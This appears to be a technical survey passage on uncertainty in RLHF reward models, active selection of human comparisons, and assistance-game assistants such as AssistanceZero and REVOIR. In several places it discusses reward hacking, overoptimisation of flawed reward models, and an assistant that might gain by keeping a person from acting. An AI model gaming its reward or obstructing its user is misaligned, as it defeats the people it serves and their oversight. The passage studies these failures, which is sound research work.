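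Pessimism can be worthwhile even if it lowers the best achievable result. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* measures risk as the chance that training leaves a policy worse than it was at the start. Its method multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of that response's reward:

r(x, y) − βσ²(x, y) log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The policy can then move freely toward responses with reliable scores but stays closer to its starting point on the rest. The best policy satisfies

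log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = (r − μ)/(βσ²) − 1,

where μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The paper leaves out μ, which is correct only if all responses to a prompt have the same variance.) If two responses start out equally likely and have equal scores but variances of 1 and 4, the policy ends up choosing the more certain one 74% of the time.

The paper proves that taking variance into account lowers the risk in a related but simpler problem. Suppose two adjustments to a policy each have a true value of 1, and their estimated values have variances of 1 and 9. Under the paper's formulas, ordinary optimization has a 26% chance of making the policy worse, and the variance-aware method has a 15% chance. If both estimates are exactly right, however, ordinary optimization gains 1.41 and the variance-aware method only 1.05.

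The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method, using the disagreement between ten scoring heads to measure uncertainty. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% with ordinary training to 5% with the variance-aware method. The average gold reward was 0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 with the variance-aware method, a difference within the noise.

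Results for two newer models were similar but less consistent, with one risk falling only from 48% to 41%. In those tests, the training reward was a random draw from an interval and the true reward was the interval's midpoint, so the stated uncertainty was correct by design. All responses were limited to 32 tokens. The method doesn't use distance, but a distance measure could replace the variance.

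An agent that rarely hacks its reward can still fail at the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reports that an agent in a small grid world almost stopped visiting trap squares with misleading rewards. Reaching the goal was worth 10, but the agent's average true return was −4.0. One of the simulated raters was programmed to give erratic rewards at the traps, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could identify such traps without that built-in signal.

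### Familiar features taken too far

Distance from the training data is a poor guide when the policy exaggerates something that raters mildly liked. A very long answer can consist entirely of ordinary sentences. Each token may be likely under Dai and colleagues' model, so their method would leave the answer's value unchanged. In the linear example of caution, the error is 4v² regardless of u. If u is length, an answer ten times longer than any in the training data gets no penalty for its length. The theorem about caution excludes this problem by assuming that the reward model scores familiar features correctly.

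AdvPO's uncertainty grows with length, but slowly if the training data contain many answers of different lengths. Suppose there are 20,000 training responses, half of 100 words and half of 200, and length is measured in hundreds of words. With λ = 1, a 1,000-word answer gets an uncertainty of 10b/√50,001, or about 0.045b. An answer with three units of a feature that appeared once in each of only five training responses gets 3b/√6, or about 1.22b, which is 27 times as much. If raters stop liking extra length beyond 500 words, the long answer's uncertainty is too small. A neural network's features need not grow in proportion to length, so an extremely long answer may look unfamiliar in practice, but neither formula guarantees it.

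The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found are even harder to detect. The human data already contained lists, but the trained policy wrote them too often. A penalty calculated from one response at a time can't detect this overuse, because each list may look normal on its own.

A KL penalty does respond to changes in frequency. If the starting policy wrote lists 8% of the time, raising this to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least

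0.5 log(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.92) = 0.61 nats.

It would charge the same amount for an equally large shift toward something people really do prefer, such as correct answers.

### Comparison with a tuned KL penalty

A KL penalty does not depend on where the reward model is reliable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it only limits how far the policy can move while optimizing the same flawed score. A penalty on distance from the training data changes the score itself, so it could in principle allow large policy changes where the reward model is accurate. To show that a distance penalty helps in practice, an experiment has to compare it with the best KL penalty.

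In best-of-n, the number of samples acts much like the KL penalty, because a smaller n keeps the output closer to the starting policy. A fair test of caution therefore lets each method use its best n, which reduces caution's advantage on GSM8K from 9.6 points to 3.3. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the advantage is only 0.8 and 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The penalty alone keeps larger advantages of 2.1 and 5.6 points on those tasks. But finding the best n requires some correct answers to check against, so a method that performs well at large n is still useful.

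AdvPO's advantage over a tuned KL penalty is unproven. Its objective includes a KL penalty, and the main comparisons don't include ordinary PPO with a range of KL weights. AdvPO also kept the policy close to its starting point, so a stronger KL penalty might have achieved some of the same benefit.

The GPT-2 experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* is better controlled. The researchers chose KL weights of 0.2 for ordinary training and 0.05 for the variance-aware method so that both would move the policies about equally far. Smaller changes overall therefore can't explain the variance-aware method's lower risk. But the experiment matched the methods at only one distance, and a larger KL weight might also have lowered the risk of ordinary training, perhaps while reducing its reward.

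Making the reward model pessimistic may remove the need for a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but policies trained on a pessimistic one did better without it. But Coste and colleagues' penalized ensembles still needed a small KL penalty to prevent performance from declining late in training.

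Some developers have dropped the KL penalty in large-scale training for reasoning. One of the examples cited in the Wasserstein paper used rule-based rewards, which don't have the errors of a model trained on human comparisons. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, while many other ways of restraining the policy had lasted only one generation of models.

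## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

An uncertainty penalty steers the policy away from responses with uncertain scores, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Asking people to compare some of those responses might remove it. Human judgments are expensive, so developers want to request the comparisons that would improve the reward model most. Gleave and Irving found that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose comparisons worked no better than choosing at random, but they could only choose from an existing set of summaries. Most newer methods choose from responses that the current policy has just generated.

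### Querying where networks disagree

The idea dates back to the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They used three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the choices. The program drew about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

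This rule had mixed results when Christiano and colleagues compared it with random queries, and it made performance worse on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation to their goal of asking the questions whose answers would be most valuable. Timing also mattered. When they asked all the questions at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward models had not been trained on clips of that behavior, so they couldn't penalize it.

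To see why disagreement might be a better guide than closeness to 50%, suppose a reward model contains many small networks. Each network predicts the probability that people prefer the first response in a pair. Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Half of the networks | Other half | Average | Variance | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
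| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

A single network that predicted only the average would treat A, B and C alike. But a rater's answer about A wouldn't help distinguish between the networks, because they all gave that answer the same probability. If a rater picks the first response in B, the networks that predicted 90% become nine times as credible, by Bayes' rule, as those that predicted 10%. The average prediction then rises from 50% to 82%.

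The last column measures this effect as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The entropy of a probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For B, the average prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and each separate prediction of 10% or 90% has 0.47 bits, so the expected information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The variance ranks these pairs in the same order and is easier to compute.

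Some methods count only which response each network favors. If a share p of the networks favors the first response, the disagreement score in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) is p(1 − p). B and C both score 0.25, although an answer about B gives 18 times as much information.

Pair D shows a weakness of all these rules. If raters would usually choose the second response, D is where the reward model most needs correcting, but the program ranks it last because the networks agree. Random queries would sometimes find such an error, but querying by disagreement can't be relied on to find mistakes that all ensemble members share, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models.

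### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an epistemic neural network to choose which comparisons to request. Such a network takes an extra input z, so it gives a score r(x, y | z) instead of r(x, y). The spread of scores across values of z represents epistemic uncertainty. In this experiment, z selected one of ten small networks that all used the same features from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. A term in the training loss pulled each network toward its own random starting weights, which helped keep the networks different.

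In each round, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 32 prompts. A selection rule picked two responses per prompt, a simulated rater chose between them, and the reward model trained on the answers. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons collected by Anthropic. The team compared four rules:

- **Passive:** two random responses.
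- **Boltzmann:** two responses drawn with probabilities that rise with their scores from a single reward model.
- **Infomax:** the pair for which the predicted preference varies most across the networks.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** two responses that each have some chance of being the best.

Double Thompson sampling takes three steps:

1. Pick a network at random and take the response it scores highest.
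2. Pick a network at random again and take the response that one scores highest.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat the second step, up to 30 times. If they still match, take a random second response.

Suppose six of the ten networks rank response X first, three rank Y first and one ranks Z first. The rule then compares X with Y about 71% of the time, and the other comparisons involve Z. It almost never selects a response that no network ranks first, however much its scores vary. Infomax, by contrast, might select two poor responses.

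Dwaracherla and colleagues tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 new responses from Gemini Nano, whose weights never changed. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that passive selection reached with 30,000. Boltzmann selection did best among the rules that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but it was well behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far short, perhaps because it kept selecting responses that earlier comparisons had shown to be poor.

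The team also tested whether the networks' disagreement was informative. In pairs A and B, for example, the networks' average prediction for one rater is 50%, but their predictions imply that two raters answering the same question will agree 50% of the time on A and 82% of the time on B. A test on repeated questions can therefore show whether a model separates its own uncertainty from disagreement among people. The ten networks did much better on such a test than a single network, although both predicted individual answers about equally well.

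### Efficient exploration at scale

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team with several of the same members. The team trained the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, as well as the reward model. They simulated the raters with another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

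Training went through up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt:

1. The policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. One hundred small networks, all using features from the same backbone, predict the preference for each pair.
3. The program sends the simulated rater the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the networks.

After each batch, the answers update the backbone, the 100 small networks and a separate main head that gives the ordinary score. Each small network adds its output to that of a fixed random network, which is meant to keep the predictions diverse. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

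The policy then learns from pairs of responses. For a response Y compared with Y′, the training signal is

P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε.

The probability is the reward model's estimate, and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance, the signals without the nudge are +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. With an illustrative ε of 0.01, they become +0.31 and −0.29. Without the nudge, the win rate of online training eventually collapsed unless the team lowered the learning rate, which reduced performance. The nudge prevented this collapse without using uncertainty estimates.

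With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched the win rate that ordinary offline RLHF reached with 200,000. But that tenfold saving doesn't all come from choosing better questions. The team compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | Current policy, updated every 64 choices | Random pair from 16 |
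| Information-directed | Current policy, updated every 64 choices | Most variable pair from 16 |

Periodic and online training both beat offline training without estimating uncertainty. Online training includes the nudge and collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, so the fair measure of what uncertainty adds is the gap between online training and the information-directed method, shown in the last two rows. The newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* notes that online training alone helped but did not match the information-directed method. The two methods also have different main heads, but this probably matters little, because the larger head did not improve the other methods.

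Some of the remaining gain may come from avoiding near-duplicates. One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would sometimes waste a question on the first pair. But the team produced this example with the networks' initial weights, before they had learned from any choices, so the disagreement reflected how differently random networks respond to different texts rather than what the data had left unsettled. Picking the two least similar responses might capture part of the benefit, but none of the four methods tests this.

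The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain after a million choices, meaning that offline RLHF would need a billion to do as well. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for that method. Setting two such curves equal shows that the gain grows as a power of n, and the power depends on the ratio of the two values of b. To go from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices to a 1,000-fold gain at a million, the ratio has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. A billion choices is also 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, so a small error in the fit, or a plateau in either curve, could change the result enormously.

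As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same simulator answered the queries and judged the final policies, so learning its biases would count as progress. The reward model is also based on the Bradley-Terry formula, which the simulator's choices follow exactly but people's choices may not. The experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn one judge's preferences, but it doesn't show whether the policy would overoptimize a reward model trained on real people's choices.

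### When informative questions make poor training data

Other experiments have found much smaller benefits, or none. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open language models and used several rules to pick one pair per prompt for an AI judge to compare. An ensemble of small networks supplied the uncertainty estimates. They used the resulting comparisons to train a new reward model and to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

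The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The first column of results averages four benchmarks, where differences below 0.8 points are within the noise. The second is for RewardBench 2, where the threshold is 2 points.

| Rule for picking the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
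| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and double Thompson sampling was also worse for the reward model. Reversed double Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one random draw from the reward model's uncertainty with the worst under another, so it favors pairs with a large gap in quality. It did well for both fine-tuning and the reward model. The last rule uses no judge or uncertainty estimate and always treats the larger model's response as the better one. It did best for fine-tuning, where much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the quality gap.

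Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling often compares two strong answers, and DPO learns little from a pair in which both are good. The reward model in the 2024 experiment was instead used to find the best of 100 responses, which requires telling strong answers apart.

This may also help explain why Asghari and colleagues did well with a variance rule that had done worse than alternatives in 2024. Their policy learns from the informative pair shown to the rater, but also from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, which give it a clear contrast. Their candidates also come from a policy that keeps improving, so infomax may have wasted fewer questions on very poor responses. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

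Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting comparisons during online DPO gave almost no advantage in win rate over random pairs, although it made each round of training take about 20 times as long. Their rule chose prompts on which the policy's output was most varied, then pairs with a large difference in implied reward. Neither step measures disagreement between reward models, so the result is only weak evidence about ensembles, but it does show that random pairs from the current policy are a strong baseline. The rule's one benefit was preventing some training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from collapsing.

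### Deciding whether to ask at all

The methods described so far request one comparison for every prompt and choose only which pair of responses to compare. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also chooses which prompts to request comparisons for. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble picks the one it scores highest. If the picks are spread over several responses, the program asks an outside judge, called the oracle, for a label. If they mostly coincide, the program uses the ensemble's average prediction as the label.

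The program measures spread as the entropy of the models' selections. The earlier split of six, three and one has an entropy of 0.90 nats, and if all ten models chose the same response it would be 0. In each batch, the program sets the threshold that best separates high-entropy prompts from low-entropy ones. A filter also removes pairs on which the individual models' predictions are close to 50%. Of the four invented pairs, it would remove A and C but keep B.

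Singhal and colleagues included the control that best isolates the value of uncertainty. They sent the same proportion of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random, leaving the rest of the online method unchanged. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than choosing at random at every number of queries tested, across three random seeds.

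The savings were useful but much smaller than tenfold. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses an independent AI judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 oracle labels, compared with 14.2% with 45,300 labels for the closest earlier method. Two Llama policies reached nearly the same final win rates as with that earlier method, using a third to two-fifths fewer labels.

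The oracle was again a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question. There was no rater noise for the filter to remove, which may be why turning the filter off made little difference. When every ensemble member makes the same mistake, the program trains the policy on the mistaken label without asking anyone, a risk that tests with such an oracle can't fully reveal. Singhal and colleagues never train the ensemble on its own labels, so at least the ensemble doesn't reinforce its own mistake.

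### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

The outside judge can also be a more capable language model that takes longer to answer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. The model scores each pair directly, so the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards isn't a problem. Its uncertainty estimate uses a final-layer covariance much like the one in the Laplace approximation. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

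The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the program sent the most uncertain pairs and when it sent the same number at random.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending the judge 42.5% of the pairs achieved 86% of the possible improvement when the program chose them by uncertainty, but 36% when it chose them at random. On RM-Bench, a harder test with misleading differences in style, sending about 44% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9% with uncertainty-based choice and to 77.1% with random choice. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs. Each pair has a known answer, so these results show directly that the uncertainty estimate helps find errors.

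The effect on a trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending the judge a similar share of pairs chosen at random gave 28.5%. Sending it 6% at random gave 26.5%, lower than without the judge, so differences of this size may partly be noise.

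Xu and colleagues don't send a pair to the stronger judge just because the predicted preference is close to 50%, since the judge can't settle which response is better if people's tastes differ. The judge's verdicts affect only the current policy update, so the reward model doesn't learn from them and will be just as uncertain about a similar pair next time. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to the reward model's training data, or sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead.

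### Who seeks the information

These methods come closer to the behavior Russell derives from assistance games than an uncertainty penalty does. They use uncertainty about preferences to decide what to ask, and AERO asks an oracle for some judgments the ensemble could have made alone. Christiano and colleagues described their setup as a special case of an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

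But the training program chooses the comparisons, not the policy. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the policy writes 16 responses and the program picks two to show to a rater. The policy gets no reward for writing a pair that would be useful to compare, because its training signal includes the main head's estimate of which response people prefer but not how much the 100 networks disagree. AERO likewise hands over the labeling of a training example, not a decision about what to do for a user.

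Training also gives the finished policy no reason to ask its user for missing information. Suppose a user requests a short summary without saying whether to write a sentence or a page. The reward model scores the policy's reply before the user can respond, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better summary it would lead to. If raters prefer immediate answers, training discourages clarifying questions however unclear the request is. The policy may learn to ask them if raters like them, but only because they score well. Both Google DeepMind papers leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

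## Assistants that act on a belief about what the user wants

In an assistance game, the agent that acts also learns what the user wants, unlike in ordinary RLHF. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for this design in the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which Shah explained in a 2022 interview on the TalkRL podcast.

Shah contrasted it with a system of two modules. One learns what people want and passes on its conclusion, which may be a distribution over several reward functions. The other then maximizes the expected reward. Such a system can ask questions while it is learning, but it can't make a plan that depends on an answer it will get later.

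### A pie with an unknown filling

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it now, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, and that the right pie is worth 9 and a wrong one 0. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another. Each hour that Alice waits at home costs 1, and the question costs 0.5. With these invented numbers, the robot's plans compare as follows:

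| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling and finish before Alice gets home | 9/3 = 3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start | 9 − 0.5 − 2 = 6.5 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill it | 9 − 0.5 − 1 = 7.5 |

The two-module system has to guess which pie Alice wants, because its second module can't ask questions. Under the best plan, the robot makes the crust first, since every pie needs one, and asks Alice before adding the filling, which it can't undo. It asks only because her answer will change what it does. If it were more than 83% sure that she wanted apple, guessing would be better than asking. If the kitchen contained only apples, the robot would be just as unsure about her preference, but asking would be pointless.

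A robot that tried to learn Alice's whole reward function before acting might ask what color she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed. The answers would be informative, but the robot is unlikely to need them. It can also learn by watching her. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl. Shah said that alternating between short periods of learning and acting doesn't solve the problem, because the learning and acting modules still don't share information.

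The paper describes how an optimal agent would behave and leaves open how developers would train one. Shah noted that human feedback could also train a system that behaves like the robot.

### A house the assistant can't see

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

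The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant share an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types (counting air). Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. Either player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Both players gain 1 point when an action brings the structure a step closer to the blueprint, and lose 1 point when it takes the structure a step further away. The players can't send messages, so the assistant has to work out the goal from what the person builds.

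The assistant's network predicts how likely each block type is at each location. This takes only 11,000 numbers, whereas no computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The predictions can't represent links between locations, such as the walls being either all wood or all stone. But they are enough to calculate the expected reward of one action, because each action changes one location. If there is a 70% chance that stone belongs at an empty location, placing it there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance is 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so doing nothing is better.

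The same network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward. The assistant combines these outputs in a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go:

1. Pick a promising action for the assistant and sample an action that the person might take.
2. Add both actions to the imagined history, and have the network predict the goal again.
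3. Calculate the reward for this step, averaged over the predicted goals.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new position, estimate the reward from there, and use the total to update the value of the earlier actions.

After many such simulations, the assistant takes an action that the search chose often. The second step lets the assistant account for the value of information. Because the person's simulated actions change the predicted goal, the search can find that waiting to see what the person does is better than building immediately.

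The assistant trains by building thousands of houses with a simulated person. The network learns to predict the true blueprints and the person's moves, and to suggest the actions that the search chooses.

### Results with simulated and real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared this method with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, on 1,000 games with new houses. The simulated person in these games imitated recorded human players.

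| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, most of the blocks that the PPO assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It had failed to work out the goal, though its inaction could look like caution. The best version of PPO had an extra incentive to place correct blocks and was rewarded only for the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting.

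AssistanceZero's advantage depended on remembering what the person had done. In a smaller test, removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to −0.6%, meaning it did slightly more harm than good. Turning off the search after training made no difference, because the trained policy had learned to respond to the person's actions without explicitly averaging over possible houses each time. The explicit distribution was therefore a training tool, and any belief that guides the finished policy is implicit in its network.

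The second comparison used a more realistic simulated person, who took 245 building actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero. The person took 240 with an assistant trained to predict the builder's actions, much like a code autocomplete tool, and 241 after that assistant was fine-tuned to imitate a human expert helper. But the expert supplied only nine games of data, so this is a weak test of imitation. The team didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because raters would struggle to judge single actions such as moving left instead of up.

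Sixteen people then built a house with each assistant, without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

### Corrections, but no off switch

The assistant dug out a foundation after a person had outlined it, and finished a roof while the person worked elsewhere. It came closest to deferring to the person when it was corrected. In one game, it built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

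An assistant that treats people's actions as evidence should accept corrections when it is unsure what they want. Suppose it is 90% sure that a wall should be four blocks high, and the person breaks a block in the fourth row. If people break a wrong block half the time and a correct one 2% of the time, the chance that the row is wrong rises from 10% to 74%. Breaking the rest of the row is then worth about 0.47 points per block. If the assistant had been 99.9% sure of the height, that chance would rise to only 2.4%, and the assistant would put the block back. As in the off-switch game, the assistant is less willing to accept corrections when it is more certain.

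The experiment didn't test whether the assistant would let a person stop it. The game has no off switch, and the person can undo the assistant's work but can't make it wait. Breaking a wrong block also earns back the point lost by placing it, so the assistant has less reason to hold back than it would before an irreversible action.

An assistant can also leave decisions to people without any belief about their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes coding assistants that learn to write only the predictable parts of a program. Each training example is the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold. If four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%, the fourth lowers the total from 77% to 31%, so a threshold of 50% would end the example after three. The programmer then makes the next choice, which may be an important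 design decision. Like the robot with its pie crust, the assistant stops where the plausible goals diverge, but this training gives it no reason to ask which goal the programmer has in mind.

### Scoring a question by the conversation that follows

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) let the conversation continue before choosing the better reply, so that a language model gets credit for the better answers its clarifying questions lead to. A simulated user answers the clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they expected.

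Suppose four people ask who won the football championship, and two mean American football and two mean soccer. An immediate answer about American football satisfies half of them. Asking which sport they mean can lead to the right answer for all four, so the question wins the comparison. If both replies satisfy the same number of users, the immediate answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions. The reasoning is the same as in the off-switch game.

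Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. Training on the new labels improved the F1 score by 4% to 5% compared with training on ordinary single-reply preferences. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it finds. In a separate test, the models were 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. GPT-4 simulated the users in these tests and had access to the answer each user wanted, which real users don't have.

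*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the idea to longer conversations. It simulates several ways a conversation could continue after a reply, scores each whole conversation by how well it serves the user's goal, and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to higher-scoring conversations. The reply can be a question, a partial draft or a full answer.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of comparisons. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, holds 32 conversations with a simulated user about each task, and a judge scores how well the final result serves the user. The training signal for a conversation is its score minus the average for that task, so a conversation that scores 0.9 in a group averaging 0.6 gets +0.3. Some simulated users are impatient, but the limit on the user's patience is the same in all 32 conversations about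 a task, so the assistant can't score above average just by drawing a more patient user. If the assistant makes near-optimal use of what it learns, maximizing the final score approximately maximizes the value of the information it gets from its questions.

This training setup is close to an assistance game, since the user has a hidden goal and the assistant's reward depends on meeting it. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed something similar for language models, with chat messages as actions, written task descriptions as goals and a second language model simulating the user. But neither Qwen3-8B nor the models in the two earlier studies maintain an explicit distribution over rewards. The range of possible goals comes from the training examples, and the policy learns which questions tend to lead to higher reward. Developers can observe when the assistant asks a question, but they can't extract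 a probability for each interpretation of the user's goal.

### An explicit belief about the user's intention

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model assistant an explicit belief about what the user wants. Its method, REVOIR, requires no training. A language model proposes several intentions the user might have, written in ordinary language, and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how much better the assistant's next action would be. The assistant asks a question only if this improvement outweighs the penalty for asking.

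Suppose a user requests a short summary, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance the user wants a paragraph and a 40% chance they want a sentence. A summary of the right length scores 0.9, and one of the wrong length scores 0.3. Writing a paragraph immediately has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, while asking first scores 0.9 minus a penalty for the question. The assistant should therefore ask if the penalty is less than 0.24.

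Suppose the user can correct a summary of the wrong length. Writing a paragraph then also leads to a final score of 0.9, and the user has to make a correction only 40% of the time. Asking is better only if a correction is more than 2.5 times as much trouble as a question. An assistant that rarely asks may therefore be behaving sensibly if its actions are easy to reverse.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given profiles of other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

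On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that chose clarifying questions by how much information they would provide was about as accurate as REVOIR itself. But GPT-5.4-mini asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions with that version and a related rule. When users could correct answers in tests with a smaller model, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. More reasoning time without REVOIR didn't have the same effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Above the low reasoning setting, it asked very few questions and seemed to spend the extra reasoning on its answer.

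REVOIR's belief is a distribution over intentions, each of which implies a reward for any answer. A language model calculates these rewards, and REVOIR treats them as exact. If the model overrates long answers whatever the user wants, the rewards under every intention share that error, and asking about the user's intention won't reveal it. The weights on the intentions are also a language model's judgments of fit, so an intention with a weight of 60% may not be right 60% of the time. An ensemble or a posterior over reward models could represent some of this missing uncertainty, but REVOIR uses neither.

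### Obstacles to larger assistance games

To learn from what people do, an assistant needs a model of how they behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the meaning of an action depends on the person's policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. If someone leaves a wall unfinished, the assistant can't interpret that without knowing whether they would normally have finished it by now.

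Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human builders. Two that chose nearly optimal actions predicted real people's moves poorly and produced the worst assistants. Models that imitated people predicted moves well but built too slowly, finishing at most 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while real people finished 95%. Adding a search for good actions to an imitation model raised the share finished to 91%, and such combinations produced the best assistants. The imitation data came from just 18 games by five people, which may be enough for building small houses but not for general conversation.

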